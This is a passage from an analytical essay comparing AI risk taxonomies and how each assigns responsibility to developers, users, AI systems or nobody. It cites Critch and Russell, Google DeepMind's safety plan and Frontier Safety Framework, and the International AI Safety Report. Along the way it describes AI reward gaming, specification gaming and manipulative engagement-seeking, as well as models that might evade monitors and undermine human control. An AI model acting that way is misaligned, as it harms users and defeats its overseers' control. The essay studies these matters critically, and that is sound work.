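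Other parts of the episode support Hendrycks and colleagues. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September essay but did not announce similar commitments. Four customers then filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. There is good reason to want a government to set the pace, since a company may lose ground if it slows down alone and may be sued if it coordinates with competitors.

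### Explaining a pressure in order to regulate it

The best defense of the compulsion language is that it justifies regulation. Boards could replace a few reckless chief executives, but if the market punishes every careful company, only a rule that applies to all of them will help. Hendrycks and colleagues make this argument explicitly. They want common safety standards so that careful developers don't lose to careless ones, and regulators whose staff don't rely on large companies for expertise. They also want the rules to favor companies with higher safety standards over those with better attorneys.

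*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* makes its boldest proposal about public control. It says that private companies may never adequately account for the risks of general-purpose AI, and that direct public control may eventually be necessary. Countries could, for example, develop advanced AI together, as they study particle physics together at CERN. This is hard to reconcile with the charge that the categories protect companies, since public control would take the most valuable technology away from them.

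The proposal for public control of AI also weakens the depoliticization charge, because it raises the kind of question about ownership that Vertesi and colleagues say the safety debate leaves out. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that AI development can be stopped, because it depends on expensive chips that governments could track and only a few organizations can afford. But their case for public control is mostly economic. They want it because companies ignore harm to others, and they write little about how citizens would decide what a public AI project should do.

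The defense works less well for conduct that has already happened, as Hendrycks and colleagues' own account of the Ford Pinto shows. They describe the growing competition Ford faced from imported cars and still report that a jury found it liable. They come close to doing the same for Microsoft, but not for OpenAI and Anthropic. They could have written that competition rewarded OpenAI for taking investors' money and that its leaders chose to take it. This would have kept the case for regulation while holding the leaders responsible for that choice.

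The center's advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would have placed obligations on developers of the most powerful models and on their cloud providers. In September 2026 the fund also signed a letter asking US Senate leaders for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

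Opponents of SB 1047 complained that it placed too much responsibility on developers, the opposite of the blame-shifting charge. CalChamber Alert's *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill* (2024) objected that developers would be liable even when a third party "jailbreaks" a model, or tricks it into ignoring its safeguards. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* warned of criminal and civil liability for actions beyond developers' control. These groups had an interest in exaggerating the bill's severity, but they plainly did not think its sponsors were excusing companies from responsibility.

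The liability proposal has made less progress than the proposals for safety rules. California's later law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents, but Senator Scott Wiener's office said it would not impose new liability for harms from AI systems. In Congress, a House Democrat has circulated draft legislation to make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

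## Critch and Russell's taxonomy built on accountability, 2023

Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of their categories a type of cause and brought companies in through remedies and examples. Another taxonomy from the same year sorted risks by what the makers of an AI system did, expected and wanted. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, asked about each risk "whose actions led to the risk, were they unified, and were they deliberate?" They called this a taxonomy based on accountability. (The title stands for "a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI", and both men worked at a research center at Berkeley.)

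When Critch (2023) announced the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, he wrote that a call for more detailed accounts of how AI could go wrong had prompted it. He and Russell were not replying to critics of risk categories. The paper still bears on the first reply, because it is a thoroughly analytical taxonomy organized around who did what.

### Five questions, six types

Critch and Russell borrowed their method from safety engineers, who start with a failure they want to avoid and repeatedly divide the possibilities so that every case falls into some category. Critch and Russell start with AI technology that harms a whole society, which includes harm to individuals if enough of them suffer it. They then ask five yes-or-no questions, all about the technology's creators.

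| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility | Go on |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | "Bigger than expected" | Go on |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | "Worse than expected" | Go on |
| Did they intend to harm anyone? | Willful indifference | Go on |
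| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Criminal weaponization | State weaponization |

The paper includes short invented stories for the first four types. In a "bigger than expected" story, a social media company generates hate speech to test its filters, and the collection leaks. In a "worse than expected" story, an email assistant learns to make users nervous because they then give it more approval, and over several years much of the population becomes secretive and easily offended. Google DeepMind's taxonomy would probably call this misalignment, but Critch and Russell classify it by what the company expected. In their scheme, an AI system can do the damage but can't be the accountable party.

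Critch and Russell also say that a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals risks that people had missed or points to measures that would help. Covering every case isn't enough, because sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case, and it would help nobody.

Sorting risks by accountability does fairly well on that standard, as the remedies show. For the email assistant, Critch and Russell discuss designing AI to treat its user's wishes as uncertain and keep learning about them. This would do little about X-corp, the company in their story of willful indifference, whose software gains users by making them cause problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changes to a profitable strategy. Here the paper recommends continual outside examination, like that faced by food and drug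 companies. The two companies' products do similar things, but the remedies differ because one company had heard the warnings.

This weakens the first reply, that the categories merely sort causes and remedies, but doesn't defeat it. Critch and Russell also sorted risks to find remedies, and it turned out that they needed to know about the company's conduct. An author who leaves that conduct out of the main categories has made a choice and should be able to explain what purpose it serves, which saying "the categories are only analytical" doesn't do.

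Accountability in this sense falls slightly short of blame, which also depends on excuses and on what else the creators could have done. But "willful indifference" is an accusation by any ordinary standard, and Critch and Russell use the word "blameworthy" in their conclusion.

### A chatbot that harms 2 percent of its users

Suppose a company launches a companion chatbot in January, after a month's trial with 500 people in which nobody noticed a problem. By September the chatbot has 10 million users, and the company's researchers finish a study of 20,000 of them. Half used the normal chatbot, and half used a version that ends very long conversations. In the first group, 500 people developed severe insomnia, compared with 300 in the second. The 200 extra cases are 2 percent of the 10,000 people who used the normal version, so if the result holds for all users, the chatbot is harming about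 200,000 people.

Most of Critch and Russell's questions are easy to answer here. One company made the chatbot, expected it to be important and didn't want to hurt anybody. The classification depends on whether the company expected a substantial risk. In August it didn't, so the harm is "worse than expected". Suppose that executives read the study in September and keep the normal version because people spend a tenth less time with the other one. Somebody who stops sleeping in November is then a victim of willful indifference, even though the chatbot and the injury are the same as in August.

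Two variations show where the scheme is incomplete. In one, the executives order the safer version on the day they read the study, but engineers need three weeks to release it. During those weeks the company expects harm but doesn't intend it, so a literal reader of the table would have to label this "willful indifference" even though the company is hurrying to fix the problem. Because the label describes an attitude and the table's question covers only expectation, a classifier would also have to ask what the company did once it knew.

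In the other variation, a lawyer persuades the company in August to cancel the study because of what it might find. Because the company refused to look, it never expects the harm and stays in the milder category. This is the more serious defect, since a company could learn to exploit it.

The law can close that loophole. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, grades the people behind an AI system by what they "knew or should have known", on a scale from negligence up to purpose. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. Its maker chose the odds but not the result of any particular throw, so it is responsible for what it knew, or should have found out, about the rare bad results. On this scale the company that cancelled its study looks reckless. Even the January trial might count as negligent, because 2 percent of 500 is only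 ten people, and without a comparison group nobody could have distinguished them from ordinary insomniacs.

Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of the people who use its products in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which for 900 million ChatGPT users would be 630,000 people. The estimate doesn't show how many of them would have been ill anyway, so someone applying the taxonomy couldn't treat it as proof that OpenAI knew it was causing harm.

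### The evidence is in the company's files

To classify the chatbot, someone would need to know the date of the study, who read it, whether users or staff had complained earlier, the cost of the safer version, and what the executives decided. The company holds nearly all of this information. Critch and Russell recognized this difficulty. In their story, an outside group audits X-corp, can't make sense of its software, and finds no fault. Readers know the company is at fault only because the story includes the employees' complaints. An outsider who had only the audit would probably choose "worse than expected".

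Courts can sometimes obtain such evidence. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that her lawyers argued the companies knew they were harming young people, and showed jurors internal Meta documents about attracting and keeping children and teenagers. The companies answered that their services could not be blamed for complex mental health problems. According to Fortune (2026), the jury found both companies negligent and found that they had acted with malice, which allowed punitive damages. Negligence and malice are not the same as Critch and Russell's types, but the jury had to take a similar step, from harm that careful people would have prevented to something worse, and doing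 so for one plaintiff took a trial of more than a month.

People are now asking the same question about chatbots. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, chiefly for claiming that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarizes an allegation that whistleblowers and other internal watchdogs had given the company reason to know of the dangers. No court has ruled on the allegation, and having reason to know of a danger is less than knowing of it. That difference could decide the category under Critch and Russell's questions, but would only change the grade on Hilbert's scale.

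Hilbert also proposes a way to deal with missing documents. When an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, courts would presume that the system was defective, and the company would have to show that it had taken adequate care. This would give the company a reason to open its files.

### Where the user goes

The three taxonomies compared earlier would all classify the invented case of the loosened phishing filter as misuse. Critch and Russell ask about creators, so they would classify it as "worse than expected" or willful indifference, if forty victims are enough for it to count at all. This almost fully meets the critics' complaint that users get the blame.

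The drawback is that the taxonomy leaves out a fraudster who merely types requests into an ordinary chatbot. The diagram defines criminal weaponization as criminals creating a harmful AI, and the text adds only people who alter someone else's, for instance by adapting delivery-drone software to carry explosives. A hospital that installs a chatbot carelessly has no obvious place either. Regulators are prominent in the remedies, but none of the five questions is about them, so a government's choice to let companies test on the public would not affect the classification.

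### When nobody is primarily accountable

Unlike the other types, diffusion of responsibility covers cases where no single institution is primarily responsible. Critch and Russell call it a "hedge" in case the other types don't cover everything. Roman Yampolskiy had assumed in an earlier taxonomy that every AI system has a creator with one intention, and Critch and Russell wanted to include harms that arise when many systems interact.

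Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market. Even there, responsibility was less diffuse than it seemed. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to fraud. Economists dispute how much difference he made, but it took an investigation to identify him.

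The word "primarily" is part of the problem. If three companies are each a third responsible, the answer to the first question is no, and the case goes into the same category as one in which nobody did anything wrong. The law doesn't treat responsibility as absent just because it is hard to divide. Hilbert points out that under American rules for cleaning up toxic waste, each contributor is liable and must prove that its share is smaller if it wants to pay less. Vaccine makers' customers pay a tax on every dose into a fund for people who may have been injured, and the fund often settles without a finding that the vaccine was the cause.

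This category also reopens the depoliticization charge. In one of the paper's stories, software takes over management, then most other jobs, until automated companies trade mainly with one another and use up the water and farmland people need. Some firms "idealistically cling" to human workers and go under. The word "idealistically" makes their failure sound inevitable, though governments could have taxed or banned what their competitors were doing. Critch and Russell know that industries fight such measures, and they cite oil companies' interference with their own regulation. They want algorithms regulated as food and drugs are. But they also expect to need a new discipline, combining fields from control theory to political theory, to "make value judgements at a global scale". Voters might reasonably expect to make those judgments themselves, but the passage mentions the public only as one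 of several bodies that might receive reports on the world's computing.

### Can a machine bear primary responsibility?

Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also sorts risks by "who or what" bears responsibility, but it includes AI systems among the candidates, while Critch and Russell consider only people and institutions, or nobody in particular.

In the case of the 2-percent chatbot, Grey and Segerie would probably call the harm misalignment before September, since the system was doing something its makers hadn't wanted. After September they would presumably still call it misalignment, and add that corporate indifference had made it worse. They describe indifference well. In their account, the makers of tobacco and OxyContin began with good intentions, learned of the harm and decided to carry on, which is the move from "worse than expected" to "willful indifference" in Critch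 and Russell's taxonomy. Yet in Grey and Segerie's taxonomy, a company can make that move without changing the harm's main category or the party with primary responsibility.

Grey and Segerie can still use part of the first reply, since they write that they sort risks by "causal responsibility" to find intervention points. CeSIA's *Risk Decomposition*, an undated and apparently earlier web version of the chapter, more bluntly calls the scheme "a categorization based on who is responsible for the risk", so the later wording looks like an improvement. But the causal reading doesn't fit Grey and Segerie's remark that systemic risks make "traditional accountability frameworks inadequate", which is a claim about who can be held to account.

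Naming the machine also does little to help find intervention points. *Astra* (2026), another taxonomy, has the same problem in a starker form. Its "entity responsible for the risk" is the AI system when the design is at fault and the end user when somebody does harm on purpose. One of its examples of a design fault is poor adaptation to local conditions, but a person did that adapting, or neglected to, and that person is the one to contact.

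Hilbert's objection is more general. People choose a machine-learning system's goal before training begins, so even a surprising result can always be traced to a human decision. Not every surprise is somebody's fault, which is partly why Hilbert assigns degrees of responsibility. Grey and Segerie give the example of OpenAI accidentally reversing the sign of the reward while training GPT-2, an early language model. While the researchers slept, the model learned to write the most offensive text it could. Grey and Segerie classify this as an accident and say plainly who made the mistake.

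They could keep their three categories and use the first reply honestly if they wrote "main cause" instead of "primary responsibility" and listed separately who has to act. Saeri and colleagues did something close to this in their survey of experts. Their 24 risks included misalignment, but the experts could rate the responsibility of only seven kinds of actor, all of them people or institutions.

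## Google DeepMind's four risk areas, 2025

Google DeepMind's researchers separate what drives a harm from who has to act on it, two questions that Grey and Segerie treat as one. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah and colleagues group risks that similar measures would reduce, and nearly all of those measures fall to the developer. They wrote the paper to explain how the company hopes to avoid severe harm, meaning incidents bad enough to "significantly harm humanity", not to answer critics of risk categories. Even so, it is the fullest statement of the first reply in the three taxonomies.

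### Grouping by remedy

Shah and colleagues ask which actor, if any, has bad intent. Their reason is practical, although the question sounds like one about blame. Checking customers' identities may stop a malicious user, but it does nothing about a malicious AI system already running on the developer's own computers.

The diagram that introduces the four areas gives each one a "key driver", and the text proposes remedies:

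| Area | Key driver | Main remedies | Covered in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user is an adversary | Capability tests, access limits, monitoring, security | Yes |
| Misalignment | The AI is an adversary | Better oversight, alignment training, limited permissions, monitoring | Yes |
| Mistakes | The real world is complex | More capable systems, staged release, no AI where the stakes are extreme | No |
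| Structural risks | Incentives, culture and the like | New norms or institutions | No |

Shah and colleagues add that "this is not a categorization", and that in a mixed case they would start with the remedies from every area involved. This is a better defense than simply claiming to be neutral. A company that labeled an incident "misuse" could not cite the paper to show that misalignment played no part, because Shah and colleagues expect many incidents to involve both.

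But a grouping by remedy depends on who is applying the remedies. A developer can retrain a model or suspend an account. A regulator can demand records, order an audit, fine a company or stop a release. To choose among these, it needs to know what the company knew and when, much as Critch and Russell do. The four areas suit an engineer at Google DeepMind, and a government or textbook author who uses them also adopts that engineer's point of view.

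One effect of that point of view is that the developer does most of the work described in the table's third column but is not among the drivers listed in the second, which are a user, a machine, the world's complexity and incentives.

The text is fairer than the diagram on this. One of the two sources of misalignment that Shah and colleagues describe, specification gaming, is the designers' error, since they reward the wrong thing and the system learns to deliver it. The definition of a system that "knowingly" causes harm is also very broad. It includes a bias that somebody could in principle detect in the system's workings, such as in software that rejects too many loan applications from minority groups. Such software is not an adversary, but a lender might cite the diagram in its own defense. The only possible reason the paper lists for the bias is a part of the model that responds to applicants'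 protected status. It doesn't mention the people who chose the training data.

Google DeepMind's everyday example of a mistake is an AI system that took a joke seriously and recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza. Google's own search engine gave that advice in 2024, but the example mentions only "AI systems". Google DeepMind says that a major part of preventing mistakes is making AI more capable, which Google wants to do anyway. It also suggests banning AI from situations where a few wrong actions could be disastrous.

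### The developer's list of jobs

Most of the paper fits the second reply, that safeguards are the developer's responsibility. Before releasing a model, the developer's staff consider who might misuse it to do severe harm and what help that person would need. They choose a level of ability at which the model would make the harm notably more likely, then test the model on safer tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. Testers can't ethically check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with the model's help, so they may have to use exam questions instead.

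They also need to try about as hard as a motivated criminal would. Shah and colleagues cite researchers who raised a model's score on a hacking test up to twentyfold with better tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. A developer that skipped this effort could honestly but wrongly report that its model was harmless.

If the model falls well short of the chosen level, the developer can argue that it is safe because it would be little help to someone trying to cause harm. Otherwise the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors use, and restricts the dangerous abilities to vetted customers. It also guards the model's weights, because a thief could undo the refusals with a little more training. A separate team then attacks these safeguards, with advantages such as full knowledge of how they work.

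The work on misalignment begins with the problem that people may be unable to judge the output of a system more capable than they are. One proposal is to have two copies of the model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge, who might have missed the flaws alone. The developer then trains the model on a wide range of situations, especially ones that make it fail. In case training doesn't work, the developer also treats the model like an employee who may be disloyal and gives it few permissions. A monitor that uses little compute checks what the model does, and more capable monitors look at the suspicious cases.

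None of this is the user's job, so the charge that the term "misuse" shifts the burden to users does not fit the paper. But the plan covers only severe harm. For ordinary harms, Shah and colleagues prefer some initial precautions, a release in stages, and tighter rules once problems appear. In the invented case of the loosened phishing filter, the forty people's loss of their savings would be one of the problems that prompt tighter rules.

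Google has since used measures like these on a real model. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on September 30 that the company would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being. In October, Dragan and Popa, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, set out the company's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows the 2025 plan closely, with sections on training, monitoring after launch, access for trusted users, outside testing and control of the AI itself. Whatever its motives, Google is giving something up for safety by holding back its best model.

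### What binds Google

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated in April, turns the plan into company policy. It sets "critical capability levels" for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and the automation of AI research. Google commits to testing a new frontier model before its first general release. If the model has reached one of these levels, Google will release it only after an internal body reviews the evidence and judges the remaining risk acceptable. The April version adds a lower threshold for models whose stealth and awareness of their circumstances might let them undermine human control. Google will also assess risky uses of those models inside the company.

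A company that followed these procedures would catch things that a careless one would miss. Their weak point is that Google decides what "acceptable" means. Google admits that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and it weighs safety against innovation. Yet Shah and colleagues had written that whether a given harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" and belongs to society. The depoliticization charge against the company is strongest here, because its researchers recognized a political question that its policy leaves the company to answer itself. Google does have to decide something before each release, even if no government has offered an answer, but it could publish the level of risk it accepts so that others could dispute it.

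On its website, Google DeepMind says the protocols in *The Frontier Safety Framework* "ensure" that its most advanced models remain reliable and thoroughly tested. The policy itself is worded more weakly, stating that the protocols aim to address severe risks and that Google may change its approach. If a model poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not dealt with, Google "aims" to share relevant information with governments.

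Google's policy gives outsiders little power. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, noted that companies said they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. Google's current version still involves outsiders only where Google considers it appropriate or a rule requires it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes the earlier thresholds and stronger security but calls the governance section thin. It points out that Google does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

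California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, adds some enforcement. It requires large developers to publish safety protocols and follow them, and lets the attorney general seek up to 1 million dollars per violation. Google's parent company took in about 350 billion dollars in 2024, or 1 million every minute and a half. A court could penalize Google for skipping a test it had said it would run, but would have much more trouble penalizing a release that Google had judged acceptable by its own standard, because the law requires Google to follow its framework and the framework lets Google make that judgment.

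### Harm that the developer accepts

Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent, so harm that the developer wants falls into neither area. If a company built a chatbot to frighten elderly people into buying insurance, and it worked, the harm would count as neither misuse by the user nor misalignment of the chatbot.

Few developers want to hurt anyone, so harm that a developer knowingly accepts is a more important gap than harm a developer intends. The hypothetical companion chatbot that harms 2 percent of its users is an example of accepted harm if the executives read the study and kept the normal version anyway.

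The users did not intend the harm, so it is not misuse. Under the paper's fuller definition, it is misalignment if the system caused it for reasons that its designers would not endorse. Before the study, the designers might have said that they did not endorse those reasons. Now they know that the chatbot works this way and have decided to keep it, which makes the harm harder to call misalignment while making the company more to blame. The harm doesn't look much like a mistake, since the company now understands the problem, and it isn't structural, because changing this one system would have prevented it.

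Shah and colleagues could fairly answer that they never claimed to cover everything, and that engineers can't debug a model without knowing what it should have done. The developer's intent is the obvious standard for that. But the taxonomy systematically leaves out the cases in which the company itself is the problem, and a safety plan that the company runs would be a poor tool for those cases anyway.

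Google's framework has the same boundary. Google DeepMind defines misuse risk as the risk that "threat actors" will exploit a model, and considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with insiders for now. Those measures may stop an engineer from selling a model to criminals, but they would not stop a chief executive from using it to manipulate customers or officials on the company's behalf.

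Better alignment could make that second danger worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that a highly capable system that reliably pursues its controllers' goals will also pursue their malicious or thoughtless ones. A few people who controlled such a system could have more power over everyone else than any technology gives today, and the two philosophers think that plausibly no human can be trusted with that much. They call this outcome misuse whether or not it goes against the developer's wishes. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier, though they think methods without this drawback are possible in principle. Their case concerns future systems and is partly speculative. Their definition of misuse does not depend on the forecast, and it includes harm done by a system that is aligned with a developer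 whose intentions are bad.

### "No single agent is at fault"

The first reply conflicts with the paper's own wording on structural risks. Shah and colleagues define these risks in the text using a test close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's, as harms that changing one person or one system would not have prevented. This definition does not mention blame, but the paper's diagram describes the same risks as harms from interactions in which "no single agent is at fault". That claim does not follow from the definition.

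Suppose two companies sell similar models. If both have strong safeguards, criminals carry out 10 serious attacks a year. If only one has weak safeguards, criminals use its model and carry out 100. If both have weak safeguards, criminals carry out 102, and each company can truthfully say that strengthening only its own safeguards would prevent just 2. Neither company could fix the problem alone, so the harm meets the definition of structural. But their choices together account for 92 of the attacks, and each could have chosen differently, so both are at fault.

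The caption is short, and Shah and colleagues may have meant only that no single agent is at fault, which would allow for several being at fault. But most readers would take it to mean that nobody in particular was in the wrong, which is how Rohin Shah himself understood the word "structural" in 2023.

The example is close to company policy. In deciding whether a risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind may consider whether rivals' public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little danger. This makes some sense, because a safeguard that criminals can easily avoid still burdens honest users. But if every company reasons this way, each can cite the others to justify its own release. Google also recommends its highest level of security for models that could fully automate AI research, and stresses that the whole field must adopt it.

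Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks from their plan, along with mistakes, which they think are much less likely to cause severe harm. Besides the need for new norms or institutions, they give several reasons for excluding structural risks. The area is much bigger than the others, each problem in it often needs its own approach, and people may first have to agree on what would count as a solution. They still call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work, and they want a broad consensus on standards to prevent competitors from racing to the bottom on safety. One careful company isn't enough, they explain, because an attacker can switch to a less careful company's model. They also expect alignment research to help governments, which could then require AI systems to follow rules too vague to write as code.

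These are good reasons for a technical paper to stay technical, but they are less convincing for some of the problems on the list. AI companions may draw people away from real relationships, and the companies that sell them decide how hard to try to hold users' attention. The list also includes the use of AI for surveillance and for keeping dictators in power. The section is supposed to cover harms that no human intends, but a dictator who buys surveillance software usually intends to watch people.

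The paper also takes some political positions, although it leaves the politics to others. Shah and colleagues warn that premature regulation can backfire, and cite the deregulation of American airlines, which they say brought economic benefits without making flying less safe. They acknowledge that not building AGI would prevent any harm from it, but reject that course because it would mean giving up enormous benefits, which they describe over several pages. At least they make this argument openly, so readers can disagree with it. Their call for consensus on standards is much vaguer about who would write the standards and what would happen to a company that ignored them.

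### Rohin Shah's own view

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, discussed some of this in an interview published in 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. He said he was speaking for himself, not for Google. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked what the 2025 paper was "committing" the company to do, Shah said he was wary of that word and preferred "planning to do".

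Shah thinks firm safety commitments are a mistake, partly because the research keeps changing. A few years ago, many researchers wanted to add writing about AI alignment to models' training data so that the models could help with alignment research. He would now rather filter much of it out, because it may teach a model to play a malicious AI or show it the safeguards it would have to evade. A company that had promised to include the material would be bound to a bad policy.

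Shah also objected that the promises don't hold. He said a company that wants to escape a commitment will be able to. His example was Anthropic, which used the word "commit" freely in its first safety policy and later softened the policy. Shah thought the softer version was better, but that the change proved his point. He trusts Google's statements more because Google is "paranoid" about making them.

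Shah is the person best placed to defend the second reply, and here he concedes a weakness in it. The jobs in the paper belong to the developer, and by his account a written promise would not make the developer do them. This opinion is also convenient for him, because he works at a company that outsiders would like to bind. But he does propose another way to check on companies, which is to give expert auditors substantial access and have them publish what they find. When Wiblin compared this to how central banks supervise commercial banks, Shah said it was almost exactly the model he would want. Bank supervisors have legal powers, though, and he was unsure whether even the auditors were feasible in the current political climate.

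When 80,000 Hours asked whether his team could veto a dangerous model, Shah said its role was advisory and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have the final say if he disagreed with a recommendation. Shah disliked the question because it treats the safety team as the company's adversary, and said he would take a serious concern to his manager, Anca Dragan, who could recommend against a launch. He also said the safety reports Google publishes with new models mainly record that the company has judged the models safe, and that giving outsiders enough detail to check that judgment matters less.

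The title of one part of the interview, "Governance might be a bigger bottleneck than alignment", is slightly stronger than what Shah said. He was discussing a future in which AI greatly speeds up AI research. He expects it to speed up alignment research too, because the work is so similar. Governing takes different skills, and he doubts that most people in governance will want to use AI for their work, so governance could fall behind. He named this as one of the two problems he would work on if he changed careers. He said somebody should be "watching the AI companies and holding us accountable", and that governments were a natural choice. He had no particular problems in mind that would require government involvement, but thought it would be shocking if there weren't any.

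## Two reference works that aim at neutrality

Rohin Shah wants outsiders to hold AI companies to account. To do that, they will need a risk survey that the companies did not write. Two prominent ones are the International AI Safety Report and the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Both sort risks partly by cause, and neither is meant to assign responsibility for them.

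### A report that recommends nothing

Governments at a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and an advisory panel with members from about 30 countries comments on drafts. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) presented the findings of 96 experts, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) revised them.

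Both editions state that they recommend no specific policies, and their writers had full discretion over the content. The 2025 edition aimed to be "highly relevant for AI policy, but not in any way prescriptive".

Both editions sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers scams, cyberattacks and help with weapons. Malfunctions range from invented legal citations to AI systems escaping human control. Systemic risks, such as lost jobs, come from the spread of AI through society. Bengio and colleagues say that the categories overlap and leave things out, but offer "a structured way to analyse different mechanisms of harm". This is close to the first reply, that the categories sort causes without assigning blame, though they did not write it as a reply.

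The definitions differ in who or what causes the harm. In malicious use, a person intends it, while in a malfunction, an AI system fails or behaves unexpectedly. Systemic risks arise from "widespread deployment", a phrase that doesn't name who deploys the systems. The developer has no role in any of the three definitions, much as in Google DeepMind's diagram.

In 2025 the writers rejected fatalism, insisting that the choices of "societies and governments" will determine AI's future. Their chapter on risk management covers more actors. It lists data and cloud providers, model developers and hosting platforms, each with its own responsibilities, and says policymakers need greater clarity about how these differ. It also describes the safety case, a document in which the maker of an aircraft or medical device must show that its product stays below the maximum risk a regulator allows. And it finds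 an advantage in nuclear regulation, which lets "a publicly accountable body define what risk is considered acceptable". Google makes that judgment for its own models. The chapter supports the second reply, that safeguards are the developer's job, and it is hard to call depoliticized, even though it recommends nothing.

### Dobbe's objection

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology responded to the 2025 edition within about a week, in the policy brief *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. Dobbe works in system safety, an engineering discipline that has studied dangerous software for decades. Its pioneer, Nancy Leveson, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and procedures, and that nobody can establish it by examining one part.

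Dobbe's main complaint is that the writers confuse safety with reliability. A face recognition system that identified members of a persecuted group without error would be more dangerous because of its accuracy. An AI weather forecast can be wrong without endangering a flight, because crews get live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. Testing the models alone would not reveal either fact.

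The 2025 glossary defines a system as one or more AI models plus components such as user interfaces and content filters. Dobbe points out that this leaves out the people who use the system and the rules they work under, and therefore remedies that involve them, such as staff training, working procedures or a ban. A technical definition can in this way narrow a political debate without anyone intending it. Dobbe also criticizes the glossary for not explaining how its risks were chosen, but credits it with discussing competitive pressure and recognizing, in one passage, the need for a system safety approach.

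Dobbe's objection about malfunctions bears most directly on blame. The writers introduce malfunctions by saying that serious risks can arise "even when users have no intention to cause harm". Dobbe asks whose intentions and responsibilities matter. Ordinary users can rarely spot a fault built into a system, whereas developers can foresee it once they know such faults occur. Dobbe concludes that the wording "could be read as a delegation of responsibility" from people who could prevent the harm to people who could not.

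Dobbe connects this to the "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a person, usually the one nearest the failure, can absorb the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator of Uber's test car, partly fits the description, though her distraction shows that being in a crumple zone doesn't make someone innocent.

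Bengio reports a case that fits at least as well. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, which gave some lawyers the confidence to use it at work. Other researchers found that it scored substantially lower under different conditions, such as when compared with people who had passed on their first attempt. Lawyers who relied on the model without enough checking faced professional consequences for its errors, though they were not the only people who had made a mistake.

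Dobbe's reading of the sentence about users is a little unfair. The sentence follows a passage on malicious users and most plainly means that AI can do damage when nobody is trying to. If anything, it excuses users. A better criticism is that it mentions users' intentions but doesn't mention anyone's duties. The reliability section partly makes up for this. It attributes failures to technical limits and to misconceptions about what AI can do, both made worse by an incentive to release products before adequate evaluation. This is close to an accusation, but it refers only to the incentive, not to the companies that give in to it. The section also calls for users to become more "AI literate", which assigns them a task.

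Bengio and colleagues write that even developers often cannot anticipate specific failures. This appears to contradict Dobbe on what developers can foresee, but they can both be right, because a company may be able to predict how often a model will fail without knowing in which cases. In one study cited in the 2026 edition, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions. If that rate held for 10,000 patients asking one question each, the developer could expect about 1,900 potentially harmful answers without knowing which patients would get them. That is enough to give the developer a duty to warn patients, fix the model or keep it away from them.

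### What changed in 2026

The writers do not appear to have published a reply to Dobbe. They did consult Dobbe, who is listed among the informal reviewers of the 2026 edition, and one of its core writers, Shalaleh Rismani, had earlier co-written a paper with Dobbe on finding hazards in AI systems. This doesn't show what Dobbe suggested or whether anybody accepted it. The wording did change, however:

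| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
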